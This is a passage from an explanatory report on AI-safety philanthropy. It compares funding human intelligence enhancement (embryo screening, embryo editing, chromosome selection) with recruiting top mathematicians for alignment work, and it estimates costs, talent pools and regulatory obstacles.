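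Nucleus's advertising in the New York subway could cause a similar confusion. Nucleus stated on one poster that IQ is "50% genetic". Even if that is true of differences across the whole population, one couple's embryos differ less, and the company's score picks up only part of their genetic differences. Kaitlyn Gallacher, the company's communications director, told Mother Jones that no genetic model determines a child's life and that Nucleus builds this into how it presents results.

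Medical bodies and some researchers reject commercial use of these scores. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main professional body for American fertility doctors, called polygenic embryo screening "nascent and unproven" and said clinics should not yet use it. Sophie von Stumm, a psychologist at the University of York who studies cognitive development, told Mother Jones that choosing embryos by these scores to get intelligent children is currently "pretty impossible". She was responding to estimates of two or three points, not to Nucleus's larger figure.

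## Is enhancement neglected, and what would a grant change?

Enhancement is neglected only in some senses of the word. A donor with an AI-risk budget might conclude from the amounts already raised that the field doesn't need her money. Preventive and Nucleus have each raised about $30 million, more than seven times the most that the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to give to enhancement in 2026.

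### Total money, the missing step, and money that would come anyway

Suppose a country has spent billions on a railway, but nobody has paid for the bridge that would join its two halves. A donor who pays for the bridge could do a great deal of good for a small sum, even though railways as a whole are well funded. But if the government was going to build it next year anyway, her gift only lets trains cross a year sooner.

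Measured by total money, enhancement is not neglected. Companies and governments spend heavily on gene sequencing, gene editing and reproductive medicine for reasons unrelated to AI. IVF alone accounted for about 96,000 American births in 2023, or 2.6 per cent of the total, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*. An advocate could object that almost none of this spending is meant to reduce AI risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's round of $2–4 million is 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of the $1.85 billion that AI safety funders expected to give in 2026. But a sequencing machine is equally useful whatever the reason it was bought, so counting only donations made for AI reasons understates what the field already has.

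The case for a grant is stronger for the missing steps than for the large fields. In *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project*, Benson-Tilsen answers "No and yes" to whether the work is neglected, and says his project has neither the ability nor any plans to speed up the large fields. The steps he considers neglected include giving laboratory-grown eggs the right chemical marks and moving single chromosomes from one cell to another. Writing as TsviBT, he advises funders to find fields that are already making good progress and pay for the neglected work that would combine them into a usable method.

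He also concedes that some of this work may be neglected because it is difficult and unpromising. The comparison between smoke alarms and road safety assumed that a small sum can buy something useful, which is true of smoke alarms because they can be bought one at a time. Laboratory programmes often can't be funded in such small amounts. If a step needs $50 million before anyone learns whether it can work, the first $100,000 may achieve nothing, even if nobody else has spent anything on it.

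The hardest thing to judge is how much money would come without a grant, because private interest can change within months. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who studied embryo editing at Oregon Health & Science University, told Undark that in six years he had seen no sign of anyone trying to take it to patients, until several companies appeared in 2025. He has since left the university to help launch a company. A donor who funded embryo editing in 2024 because they believed no investor would fund it would have been proved wrong within about a year.

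### Why the middle steps get little money

Benson-Tilsen blames part of the neglect on academic caution. Universities do most of the important science, but he thinks they reward discoveries more than plans for a technology and press researchers to avoid needless controversy. A biologist can therefore build a career studying how chromosomes separate without asking whether parents could choose among them.

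The caution may also be sound. The organisers of the most recent international summit on human genome editing, in 2023, said that nobody had shown it to be safe in embryos that would become children, and that public debate was unfinished. In May 2025 three professional societies in gene and cell therapy estimated that research into the risks would take much more than a decade. Scientists who agree that the work is premature will hold back on purpose, and a funder cannot easily hire them.

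American law restricts federal funding for embryo research and discourages private investment in embryo editing. The Dickey-Wicker Amendment, a clause that Congress has attached to its spending bills since the 1990s, prevents federal agencies from funding research that creates or destroys human embryos. A separate clause, which Congress has renewed every year for about a decade, bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering trials of edited embryos. Private laboratories may still edit embryos in a dish in most states, but investors cannot expect to sell a resulting treatment in the United States until Congress drops the second clause.

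In *Policy recommendations regarding reproductive technology*, the Berkeley Genomics Project asks Congress to repeal both. It also wants scientists to be allowed to grow embryos for 28 days instead of the usual 14, because the third and fourth weeks would show whether embryos made by new methods develop normally. The 14-day limit is law in some American states and many other countries.

These rules explain less of the neglect than they seem to. Neither federal clause covers work on sperm, stem cells or animals that doesn't create a human embryo, and most of the middle steps begin with such work. American law also doesn't bind other countries. In 2016, Japanese scientists working largely with public money made fertile mouse eggs from skin cells.

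Long delays are a bigger problem for investors. Someone who wants a return of 20 per cent a year needs about $2.50 back for each dollar after five years, but about $38 after twenty. Investors also earn nothing from a safer world. If enhanced people solved alignment in the 2070s, everyone would benefit, but the company that made their births possible could not charge for that benefit.

Some intermediate steps have their own customers, though. Infertile couples would pay for eggs made from their skin or blood cells, which helps explain why Conception could raise $38 million for a technology that enhancement also needs. Hardly anyone needs chromosome selection for another purpose, so its developers have to persuade investors to wait until the whole method is ready.

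Patents add another obstacle for companies. The Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard, which licenses base editing and prime editing, told Undark that its written licences prohibit any use for modifying the human germline. Nonprofit institutions do not need a written licence for internal research, so a donor can fund university experiments that a company could not do under these licences. A clinic would still have to wait for the institute to change its policy or for the patents to expire.

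### What a donor could fund

Advocates have published long lists of projects. The table gives some of them, with a judgement on whether anyone else would pay.

| Project | What it would provide | Who might pay without a donor |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on identifying and moving single chromosomes | Evidence on whether chromosome selection can work | Investors, once early results look good |
| Checks on whether many genetic effects add up | Evidence on whether large gains in IQ are possible | Hardly anyone |
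| Independent tests of companies' genetic scores | Figures that parents and donors can trust | The companies, but they have a conflict of interest |
| Safety standards for new reproductive methods | An agreed account of what a laboratory must prove | The companies, with the same conflict |
| Simpler import rules for primate cells | Less delay for some laboratories | Hardly anyone, because every laboratory shares the benefit |
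| Studies of public opinion | Knowledge of what people would accept | Universities and polling organisations, which already do |
| Conferences | Contacts between scientists, investors and parents | Ticket buyers and companies, in part |

Chromosome selection has the largest potential gain of these. Embryos come as complete sets, so one with an excellent copy of chromosome 1 may have a poor copy of chromosome 7. A laboratory that could choose each chromosome separately would avoid this compromise. A child inherits 46 chromosomes, 23 from each parent. If each one contributed equally to the differences between siblings, choosing the better of two versions of every chromosome would raise the score by

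√46 × 0.56 ≈ 3.8

standard deviations of the differences between siblings. Choosing the best of ten whole embryos raises it by 1.54. With a score as accurate as Nucleus claims for its own, the gains would be about 18 and seven IQ points. Real chromosomes differ in length, which makes the advantage slightly smaller, and the calculation assumes a laboratory could do this for the mother's chromosomes as well as the father's.

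Chromosome selection is difficult because a laboratory has to know which version of a chromosome it has, and sequencing normally destroys the DNA it reads. In 2026 the Berkeley Genomics Project published the first of about three planned reports on chromosome selection, which covers ways to identify chromosomes. GeneSmith guesses that a year of experiments would cost $1–3 million, which an AI-risk donor could afford. An investor might pay the same amount in return for a patent, but would have to believe that customers and regulators would eventually accept the method.

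The best use of money on the list is probably a test of whether genetic effects keep adding up, as most estimates of large IQ gains assume. Benson-Tilsen has suggested testing this with livestock. Breeders have greatly raised milk yields, so a geneticist could build a genetic score from 20-year-old cattle data and see whether it predicts the yields of today's herds. Another proposal is to rebuild a human score using only people who already score very high or very low, and check whether it picks out the same variants. Neither test would settle the question, since intelligence may work differently from milk yield and nobody now alive is as far from average as the proposed children. But each would need mostly existing data and a geneticist's time. A company that sells embryo selection has little reason to publish a discouraging result, but a donor would benefit from one because it could save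 her from making a much larger grant for editing.

Independent tests of genetic scores would mainly help people buying today's embryo selection, which raises intelligence too little to matter for AI risk. The tests would also show which scores a stronger method could rely on. The Berkeley Genomics Project would like to pay someone to apply for grants for these tests and for a database of genes and traits from underserved populations. Public agencies already fund such databases, so a few thousand dollars spent on a good application could bring in much more. That public money would be moved from another medical project, so the loss would fall on others rather than on the AI-risk donor.

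Safety standards could also have a large effect for their cost. The project criticizes the FDA for not telling inventors in advance what evidence it would accept, and for telling them only after they run a study whether it could have shown safety. A panel of academics could draft a standard for perhaps a hundredth of the cost of one failed study. However, the FDA is barred from considering any evidence on edited embryos, so the standard could not be used for them until Congress acts.

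The request about primate cells is more modest. American rules under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, apply to imported cell lines as well as to animals, and the project says approval can take a year or more. Shipping cells grown in a laboratory doesn't harm wild monkeys, and a few weeks of a lawyer's time might be enough to request an exemption. Funding that work would be extremely cost-effective if a delayed shipment were holding up the first enhanced births, but other steps are much more likely to be the cause of any delay.

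Other people already study public opinion. In 2020 the Pew Research Center surveyed people in 20 countries and found that majorities in every one favoured editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease. Brian Armstrong used Pew's figures when he announced that he wanted to invest in embryo editing. In the same survey, majorities in 16 of the countries called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. Sam Riedijk, a medical psychologist who leads a Dutch project on public dialogue, told Undark that question wording can sway answers. Her group reviewed a decade of studies and found that participants tended to be highly educated and white. Another poll would add little. A donor might learn more from long discussions with people whom earlier studies missed, though these would be unlikely to lead to an enhanced cohort any sooner.

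### The Berkeley Genomics Project's accounts

The Berkeley Genomics Project mainly runs conferences and publishes articles, so it is a good test of what a small grant buys. In early 2025, Benson-Tilsen asked donors on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, for up to two years' salary and money for research contractors and events. He said he had no other funding and was living on his savings. A minimal grant would let him keep his apartment for another month, and the full amount would let him stop fundraising and hire help.

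By about January 2026, Benson-Tilsen had received 24 donations through the site, totaling $106,502. One gift of $75,000 made up 70 per cent of the total, and half were for $200 or less. He had withdrawn $26,985 in three payments of about $9,000, leaving $79,517. The project also takes donations through another nonprofit, Hack Club, so its total income may be higher.

For this money, the project held a small conference with six speakers in April 2025, a summit in June that drew more than 100 people, and another summit in June 2026. Benson-Tilsen also wrote a book on technical methods and published recordings of the talks. He says he introduces people to one another and helps researchers find funding. If the withdrawals covered most of the costs, the project did a lot for a few months of one alignment researcher's salary.

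Whether it has brought any method closer is much less clear. Undark reports that Stephen Hsu, a physicist who co-founded the embryo-screening company Genomic Prediction, left the 2025 summit convinced that the technology for editing embryos was "much closer than I previously thought". He does not work on editing, so his change of opinion is not evidence that any research changed. A laboratory that started an experiment because of the summit, or a scientist who moved into the field, would be stronger evidence. A donor could ask Benson-Tilsen for examples.

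He gives several reasons not to donate. The team has two people, neither trained in biology or genetics, and he calls it "largely unproven". Regulation blocks much of the field. His original plan included working with policymakers on legal rules, but in December 2025 he wrote that the project could do little about those rules directly. Donors may also attract unfriendly press coverage.

He writes that there may not be much philanthropic money to tap, and that companies may be unable to reach the goal through profitable projects. In that case, the project would have few donors to guide towards work that investors won't fund. He also fears that the money exists but the project cannot get access to it. If others have money and are waiting for good proposals, it makes sense for a donor to pay for introductions and roadmaps. If nobody else will pay, she should fund the experiments herself, since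 a better list of experiments would not get them funded.

In the December appeal, Benson-Tilsen asked for more money to hire a video editor, academic consultants and someone to run the next summit. Donors had already met the minimum the project needed to keep operating, and at the earlier rate of withdrawal the balance would last more than two years. His co-founder, Rachel Reid, was apparently still unpaid. He also suggested that anyone thinking of giving more than $20,000 might consider supporting scientific research instead. This advice, unusually candid for a fundraiser, suggests that the project could use tens of thousands of dollars more, but not millions.

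### What AI-risk donors have given

Few AI-risk donors have published grants for enhancement. The largest commitment is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round, which has yet to name its recipients. The organisers say their new themes may not have found support in earlier rounds. About 86 per cent of the fund's roughly $34 million in 2025 went to work on AI.

Some of the $2–4 million may not go to intelligence. The organisers include philosophical research on how people should use enhancement, and their examples of self-enhancement include eyeglasses and antibiotics. The sum is also small compared with the cost of the laboratory projects available to fund. Velychko's $4 million for the first marmoset tests of super-SOX could use up the whole round, and the $8 million that GeneSmith wanted in 2025 is at least twice the size of the round. Other donors would therefore still find large projects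 to fund, though they would be choosing from projects the fund's recommenders had turned down or could not afford.

The fund may have supported a related company earlier. Longterm Wiki, which compiles grant records, lists a grant from the fund to Ovelle Bio, apparently the same Ovelle that hopes to make human eggs from stem cells. This listing is weaker evidence than an announcement from the fund itself, and a funder could support Ovelle solely to help infertile couples.

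ACX Grants, run by the blogger Scott Alexander, has no separate round for enhancement. Its money comes from readers and other donors, many of whom care about AI risk. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) lists 42 grants chosen from 654 applications, leaving out a few that recipients wanted to keep secret. None of the listed grants is for genetic or neural enhancement, though they include AI policy work in Australia and Europe, and genetically engineered corn. The closest to enhancement is the largest listed grant, $150,000 to help put air purifiers in schools, partly because cleaner air may raise test scores. Any such gain would be far too small to affect alignment research.

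This is weak evidence that the donors rejected enhancement, because nobody outside the programme knows how many enhancement proposals it received. A shortage of credible applicants would produce the same list. A new donor's money helps if good proposals are going unfunded, but does little if there are none. She can ask any project that approaches her whether it has applied to ACX Grants or to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants on AI risk, and what answer it received.

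Individuals have given smaller sums. Besides Kennedy's $7,000, the Berkeley Genomics Project received gifts of $5,000 and $10,000 on Manifund, and most of the rest were much smaller. In the comments there, one donor called the work "very neglected" and another reader was surprised that so few people funded it. Philanthropists probably do neglect it, but the field looks less neglected if investment in screening, editing and egg-making companies also counts.

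### Whether private money replaces a grant or follows it

A sceptic could argue that a grant is redundant because investors already fund embryo editing, even though nobody can yet legally sell it in the United States. The market for disease prevention alone cannot easily explain this investment. A 2019 study of 19 single-gene disorders, described by Undark, estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples who are almost certain to pass a disorder to every embryo. Editing could become a large business if parents also used it to lower the risk of common diseases or to raise intelligence. Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, told the 2025 summit that editing embryos makes sense only for enhancement. If investors agree, they may eventually pay for the steps that donors call neglected.

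Berry also said that with enough money someone could transfer an edited embryo abroad within 12 to 24 months, far sooner than the professional societies think safe. If he were right, a donor would gain almost no time by adding her money to his. But a first pregnancy with one or two edits would leave most of the work on strong enhancement undone, and companies that can profit from a modest product may have little reason to go further.

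Advocates draw the opposite conclusion from the same investors' behavior. They argue that private investors are waiting for proof, so a donor who pays for it could bring in far more money than she spends. One precedent is the contraceptive pill. In the 1950s the heiress Katharine McCormick paid for most of the research that led to it, at a time when governments and drug companies largely avoided the subject. The drug company Searle supplied a hormone for the trials and in 1960 began selling the pill as a contraceptive in the United States. But McCormick's researchers could use hormones that chemists had already made, while nobody has yet made a usable human egg from a skin cell or a child with dozens of chosen edits. People are also more likely to remember a gift like hers than one that led to nothing.

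Advocates often express this kind of effect as a ratio, which can mislead. Suppose a donor spends $2 million on a test of chromosome selection, and a good result would draw $50 million from investors. If investors would eventually have run the test themselves, her grant changes only its date, so she can't claim that each of her dollars moved 25. If they would have run it three years later, and there is a one-in-five chance that chromosome selection becomes the first usable route, she brings the first usable route forward by 0.6 years on average. With the median expert's dates for AGI, a year is worth 4 basis points, so she pays about $0.8 million per basis point. If investors would have run the test only a month later, the same grant costs about $30 million per basis point, and the $50 million doesn't affect either figure.

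If the yearly risk is a tenth as large, the two prices are about $8 million and $300 million, one well below the $100 million bar and the other well above it. Both prices also depend on no other step delaying the first births.

It is hard to tell how much credit anyone deserves for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's enhancement round. The round's $2–4 million is roughly 19 to 38 times what Benson-Tilsen had raised on Manifund by early 2026, and he is now one of its recommenders. If his writing and events persuaded the organisers to create the round, his donors got a remarkable return. But the fund opened rounds for climate change and animal welfare at the same time, and Tallinn may have become interested in enhancement without any help. If the donations raised the chance of the round by 10 percentage points, they moved $200,000 to $400,000 in expectation, which is still more than the donors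 gave. However, nobody has evidence for the 10-point figure.

When a company is doing the work, a donor can protect herself against some of this uncertainty by investing instead of making a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets companies apply for either. If other investors would have paid the same price, her shares should be worth about what she paid, and she may later be able to sell them and fund alignment research with the proceeds. If nobody else would have invested, she has probably made a poor investment, but she has funded work that would not otherwise have happened. The protection is only partial, because shares in young companies are hard to sell and usually end up worthless. Work that no company would own, such as the cattle study, still needs a grant.

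## Recruiting exceptional people instead of creating them

A donor who wants more capable people to work on alignment could also recruit exceptional adults. She would not have to wait 20 years for enhanced children to grow up, and she could judge the recruits' work and character before paying them. Whether recruiting can replace enhancement depends on how many living people have the ability that alignment needs, and on whether anything would persuade them to switch fields.

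### How many such people are alive

The table applies the bell curve to a population of one billion and to the world's eight billion people, and compares the results with the roughly 600 people who did technical work at AI safety organisations in 2025.

| Ability at or above | People per billion | People alive | People alive for each technical safety researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ 145 (three standard deviations) | 1.35 million | 10.8 million | 18,000 |
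| IQ 160 (four) | 32,000 | 253,000 | 420 |
| IQ 175 (five) | 287 | 2,300 | 4 |
| IQ 190 (six) | 1 | 8 | 0.01 |
| IQ 205 (seven) | 0.001 | 0.01 | almost none |

An employer would look for more than a test score. About a third of the people with an IQ above 160 are children or past working age, which leaves roughly 165,000. If one in ten of those has advanced training in a relevant subject, one in ten of the trained people chooses research questions well, and one in ten of the remainder would take the job, 165 people are left. These fractions are invented, but 165 researchers would enlarge the technical field by more than a quarter. Enhanced people would need the same interest and judgement.

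The lower rows of the table are much less reliable than the top one. Test makers fit scores to a bell curve by ranking a sample of people. A sample of a few thousand will usually contain nobody above 160, so the curve there is an extrapolation, and small errors in its shape greatly change the estimates. If the true spread of ability were 10 per cent wider than the curve assumes, a billion people would include 138,000 above 160 instead of 32,000. If it were 10 per cent narrower, they would include 4,400. Luck also affects test scores, so many people who score 160 once would score lower on a second test. Illness, hunger and missed schooling lower scores in poor countries, so some children there who could have reached 160 never will.

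### What becomes of talented teenagers

The best evidence on how much talent goes unused comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Each country sends a team of up to six, and each contestant attempts six hard problems worth seven points each. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) used databases of doctorates and mathematical publications to follow all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. By talent they mean a teenager's ability to solve problems, whether it comes from genes or practice, a distinction that doesn't matter to an employer.

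Each additional point, out of a possible 42, was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easy ones. The differences were greatest at the top. Gold medallists who took a doctorate in mathematics were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the subject's highest prize, as people with doctorates from the ten leading departments. That ratio is based on only about nine Fields Medal winners among the 4,710, but it agrees with the studies of precocious children, which also found that greater ability kept predicting greater achievement at the highest levels.

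Most contestants left mathematics. About 22 per cent earned a doctorate in it, and even among gold medallists only about four in ten did. Some of the others will have done valuable work elsewhere, but a recruiter could start with a list of the contestants' names.

Agarwal and Gaule also found that, among contestants with the same score, those from low-income countries were about 15 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate than those from rich countries, 26 per cent of whom earned one. The contestants from low-income countries had about 29 per cent fewer publications and 43 per cent fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule give these gaps as 34 and 56 per cent, but those are differences on a logarithmic scale, which overstate percentage losses this large.

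If contestants from poorer countries had all produced as much as those from rich ones, total publications would have been 10 per cent higher and citations 17 per cent higher. The gain is modest because about half of the contestants already came from rich countries. Agarwal and Gaule suspect that a larger loss happens earlier, among children who never reach a contest. Rich countries have about 15 per cent of the world's people but supplied 48 per cent of the contestants and 64 per cent of the gold medallists. Taken at face value, this implies that the world would have more than four times as many teenagers of gold-medal standard if every country found and trained them as well as rich countries do. But the limit on team size is the same for every country, whatever its population, so part of the imbalance comes from the rules.

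Agarwal and Gaule suggest fellowships, more recruitment from poor countries by leading universities, and better mathematics departments in those countries, but they tested none of these. They also could not tell whether contestants from poor countries gave up mathematics for lack of money, because their universities were weak, or because they preferred other careers. Fellowships would help in only some of these cases.

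A rough cost estimate is still possible. Suppose a fellowship costs $50,000 a year for five years, and that offering one to every contestant from a low-income country closed the whole gap. The donor would fund about 26 doctorates for every 15 that would not otherwise have happened, at a cost of about $430,000 for each additional mathematician. If one in ten of them later worked on alignment, the cost would be about $4.3 million per alignment researcher. Restricting the fellowships to people who want to study alignment would make this figure much lower.

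Help with migration could be even cheaper. The ten leading departments in the study were all in the United States, Britain or France, and contestants from low-income countries were about half as likely to take a doctorate at one of them as equally high-scoring contestants from rich countries. If visa fees, a lawyer and a move cost $20,000 per applicant, and one applicant in ten became a researcher only because of the help, each additional researcher would cost $200,000. The Olympiad data don't show how often a visa is the obstacle.

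These schemes would also work sooner than enhancement. Nine in ten of the contestants who earned a mathematics doctorate did so within 13 years of their last Olympiad. A student a donor found in 2027 would probably be qualified by 2040, when an enhanced child born in 2037 would be three years old.

Contest results may predict success in alignment research less well than in mathematics. An Olympiad problem has a known answer, and contestants have a few hours to find it. *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and "Genius"* quotes the number theorist Goro Shimura, who thought many exam problems of this kind were artificial and depended on clever tricks. Contest scores predicted success in mathematical research even though it is also unlike a contest, but mathematicians, unlike alignment researchers, can usually check whether an answer is right.

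### Attempts to hire the best mathematicians

In 2022 P., a user of the online forum LessWrong, posted a draft letter asking Terence Tao, one of the most accomplished living mathematicians, to work on alignment. Yudkowsky had already written that MIRI would certainly pay Tao if he wanted to work on it. But Yudkowsky's advisers kept telling him that nobody can pay people at that level to work on problems that don't interest them, and he thought experience with university professors had confirmed this. P. did not know of anyone who had asked Tao.

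Readers advised against sending the letter. Several thought its urgent tone would put Tao off, and one argued that mathematicians respond to a precise problem in their own area. Another disputed the advisers' claim, noting that Abhinav Kumar, who helped work out the densest way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions, had left a post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a hedge fund, and that the Chinese company Huawei had recruited four Fields medallists. P. dropped the plan after hearing that someone better placed would contact Tao. Tao has since taken up AI as a tool for mathematics and has a grant to build what his university, UCLA, calls an AI research partner.

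Others proposed much larger sums. *Recruit the World's best for AGI Alignment* suggests paying about $5 million for a year's work to people such as Tao or the champion programmer Gennady Korotkevich. A reader of P.'s post described a plan to pay 100 leading mathematicians and machine-learning researchers $1 million each for a year, with a $100 million prize for anyone who solved alignment. Even if they all failed, some might keep working on alignment and tell their colleagues about it. The salaries alone would cost $100 million, so the year's work would have to lower the risk by one basis point to be as cost-effective as a good alignment grant.

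A prize costs nothing until somebody wins it, but it needs a judge who can recognise a solution. In a discussion of *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, a similar proposal, one participant expected that a thousand hired researchers would find a thousand reasons to think they had solved alignment, without understanding what was hard about it. Smaller prizes for partial ideas avoid some of this difficulty. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, asked the public for ways to make an AI system reveal what it knows. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. The problem is still open, and is the subject of one of the 15 projects listed under *Mathematics for Safe AI* by ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research. ARIA gives each project up to £500,000.

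One well-known theorist, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, did accept an offer. According to a reader of P.'s post, he had said he might spend a year on alignment for $500,000. In June 2022 he announced a year's leave to work on it at OpenAI, and he stayed for two. He devised a hidden statistical watermark for AI-written text, which OpenAI had not released when he left. This was useful work on a well-defined question, but it was far from the problems that advocates of enhancement think are too hard for living people.

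By 2026 advances in AI had given mathematicians a reason to take an interest in AI safety. Huxiu's *菲尔兹奖得主Jacob Tsimerman宣布加盟OpenAI安全部门* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto helped check an OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's conjecture in May, and that he had once tried the same idea but given up because it would take too long. He won a Fields Medal in July and announced at the press conference that he was about to join OpenAI to work on safety. He had already stopped taking doctoral students because he thought the profession might not survive.

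Tsimerman thinks that current safety practice consists of asking a model to behave, checking whether it does, and stopping there if it behaves for long enough. He would prefer stricter tests in which a model cannot take certain actions until it has met other conditions, though he admits this is much easier said than done. Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026) summarises the *New Scientist* interview in which he explained this.

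In the end he did not take the job. In September he and Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that it aims to develop methods for quantifying AI risks. Jackson writes in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, an interview with Tsimerman, that the institute is hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other fields. Its first $10 million came from Coefficient Giving, and it is seeking more funding. Its first research term starts in January.

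The largest open competition has been the Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute's pooled fund. Griffin (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* that more than 800 teams from 42 countries applied for the first round and 60 won grants. The winning projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The 60 projects received about £27 million in total, an average of about £450,000 each.

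| Scheme | Cost | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | £450,000 per project on average | Grants awarded early in 2026 |
| ARIA's mathematics projects | Up to £500,000 per project | Under way |
| Mathematical AI Safety Institute | About $250,000 per theorist, if the first $10 million pays for 40 | Starts in January |
| Aaronson's offer | $500,000 for a year | He worked at OpenAI instead |
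| The plan for 100 researchers and a prize | $1 million each for a year, plus $100 million for a solution | Proposal only |
| *Recruit the World's best for AGI Alignment* | $5 million for a year | Proposal only |

The schemes under way are too new to have produced much, so recruiting can only be roughly compared with enhancement. On the logarithmic curve for a field of 1,100 people, one more researcher reduces risk by 16 microdooms, or 0.16 basis points. If that takes ten years, a researcher who costs $250,000 a year reduces risk at about $16 million per basis point, and one who costs $1 million a year at about $63 million. The illustrative cost of enhancement was $25 million to $250 million per basis point, depending on when AGI is likely to arrive.

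The curve is crude, and it describes an average researcher. If an exceptional researcher achieved five times as much, a donor could pay them $5 million a year and still reduce the risk by a basis point for $63 million. But if alignment is too hard for anyone alive to solve, recruiting exceptional people would not reduce the risk, whatever their salary.

### Whether the best minds have already tried

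Advocates base their reply mainly on that last possibility, which Benson-Tilsen thinks likely. People of great ability have already worked on alignment. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 essay, treats Critch, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, all well known in AI safety, as the equals of top mathematicians in mathematical ability. If people at that level have not solved alignment after years of work, hiring more of them may not help.

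The record is too thin to support so strong a conclusion. A few dozen very able people, many working with little money and no clear way to test their ideas, are a small sample of the 250,000 or so with IQs above 160. It is also misleading to say that the others declined, because hardly anyone had asked them by 2022, when many saw the danger as speculative. According to the essay, colleagues who stared in disbelief when its author explained *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025 were asking in 2026 what they should do. The organisers of a six-week programme at the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute in late 2025 wrote that many mathematicians wanted to contribute but lacked a clear way in. A donor can provide one without enhancing anyone's intelligence, by paying someone to write down precise problems and run a place to work on them.

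Advocates can also point to the pay and computing power at leading AI companies. Senior scientists there earn $500,000 to $1.5 million a year, compared with $150,000 to $350,000 for tenured professors, according to Huxiu. Huxiu puts the cost of one large experiment at tens of millions of dollars, while a university group may have a few hundred thousand to a few million a year for computing. In December 2025 the number theorist Ken Ono gave up a chair at the University of Virginia to join Axiom Math, a company one of his students had founded.

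High pay at AI companies makes recruitment harder, but enhanced people would get the same offers. A donor who hires an adult can match the salary and assess the person first, while a donor who funds embryo research has no claim on the career a child will choose 20 years later, when AI companies may pay even more. Pay also doesn't always decide where people work. Jacob Tsimerman first thought that an AI company was the best place to work on safety, as BetaKit reported in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*, but within two months he had founded a nonprofit.

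Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reed (2026) in an interview that many safety researchers should leave AI companies for governments or nonprofits, because each one adds less where so many already work. His organisation, Resolution, plans to combine mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists with AI systems that suggest conjectures, search for counterexamples and check proofs. He would consider it useful to prove that a whole family of training methods must fail. This work suits very able theorists, and the AI systems would let a small group do more of it.

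Recruitment cannot supply ability beyond that of anyone alive. Benson-Tilsen told a donor on Manifund that solving alignment might be quicker than persuading the whole world to stop, because alignment is a technical problem that could in principle be solved "in a basement with 10 geniuses". If the ten need to be five standard deviations above average, a normal curve implies that about 2,300 such people are alive. If they need to be six above, there are about eight, and a recruiter would have to find and persuade every one of them. At seven, Benson-Tilsen's target, there is nobody to hire. In the same comment he conceded that alignment might be harder still, and coordination easier than he thought.

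Wentworth's requirement, at the other end of the range, is that researchers be at about the level of a physics postdoc. In a summary of their paper, Agarwal and Gaule mention a reported average IQ of about 140 for physicists with doctorates. By the curve, about 31 million people have an IQ of 140 or above, far more than any recruiter would need.

### A thousand von Neumanns

Suppose a donor could hire a thousand people of John von Neumann's ability tomorrow. This thought experiment removes the wait and the biological uncertainty of enhancement, and leaves the question of what such people would achieve. Nobody knows where von Neumann would fall in the table, because no test could have measured it. If he was five standard deviations above average, more than a thousand people of his ability are already alive. If he was six, a thousand would be 125 times the number alive today.

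Von Neumann's career is some guide to how people like him could contribute to alignment. During the Second World War he helped design the shaped explosive charges that compressed the core of the first plutonium bomb. The goal was exact, and engineers could check the calculations by setting off test charges. A thousand people like him would probably make rapid progress on the parts of alignment where goals are similarly exact and results can be tested, including those where researchers already have a reliable way to score results. AI agents are also making progress on those parts, for much less money.

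Von Neumann was less reliable where he could not check his conclusions. In the 1920s he worked on the mathematician David Hilbert's programme to prove that arithmetic contains no contradictions, and expected it to succeed. In 1930 Kurt Gödel, then 24, announced a result that showed it could not succeed in the form Hilbert wanted. Von Neumann saw the importance of this almost at once, and within weeks he independently worked out a major consequence that Gödel had already found. After the Second World War he favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union because he thought another war was unavoidable, but that war never happened.

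These episodes support part of what Yudkowsky and Soares hope for. Von Neumann could recognise a correct argument against his own view faster than almost anyone, which is valuable in a field where people disagree about whether they have solved anything. But he had not doubted the programme before Gödel's proof, and no proof was available about the Soviet Union. A thousand people like him working on alignment might soon agree on which existing methods fail, but they would be much less likely to agree that a new method was safe. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that this is why they want people one or two steps beyond him.

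Employing them would also be difficult. A thousand recruits would raise the technical field from about 600 people to 1,600. At $250,000 each, they would cost $250 million a year, which donors could afford from the $1.85 billion they expected to give in 2026. At $1 million each, they would cost more than half of that. Research groups would need managers, computers and access to the newest models, and the institute Tsimerman founded is planning for only dozens of people. Only the AI companies could absorb a thousand quickly.

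Rafe Kennedy's fear that von Neumann would have worked on making AI more capable matters most here. Von Neumann's career gives it some support. Alongside his professorship, he advised the army, weapons laboratories and IBM, and he was one of the main designers of the modern computer. With those interests, he would have found a frontier AI company hard to resist. But nobody can know what he would have thought of the warnings about AI.

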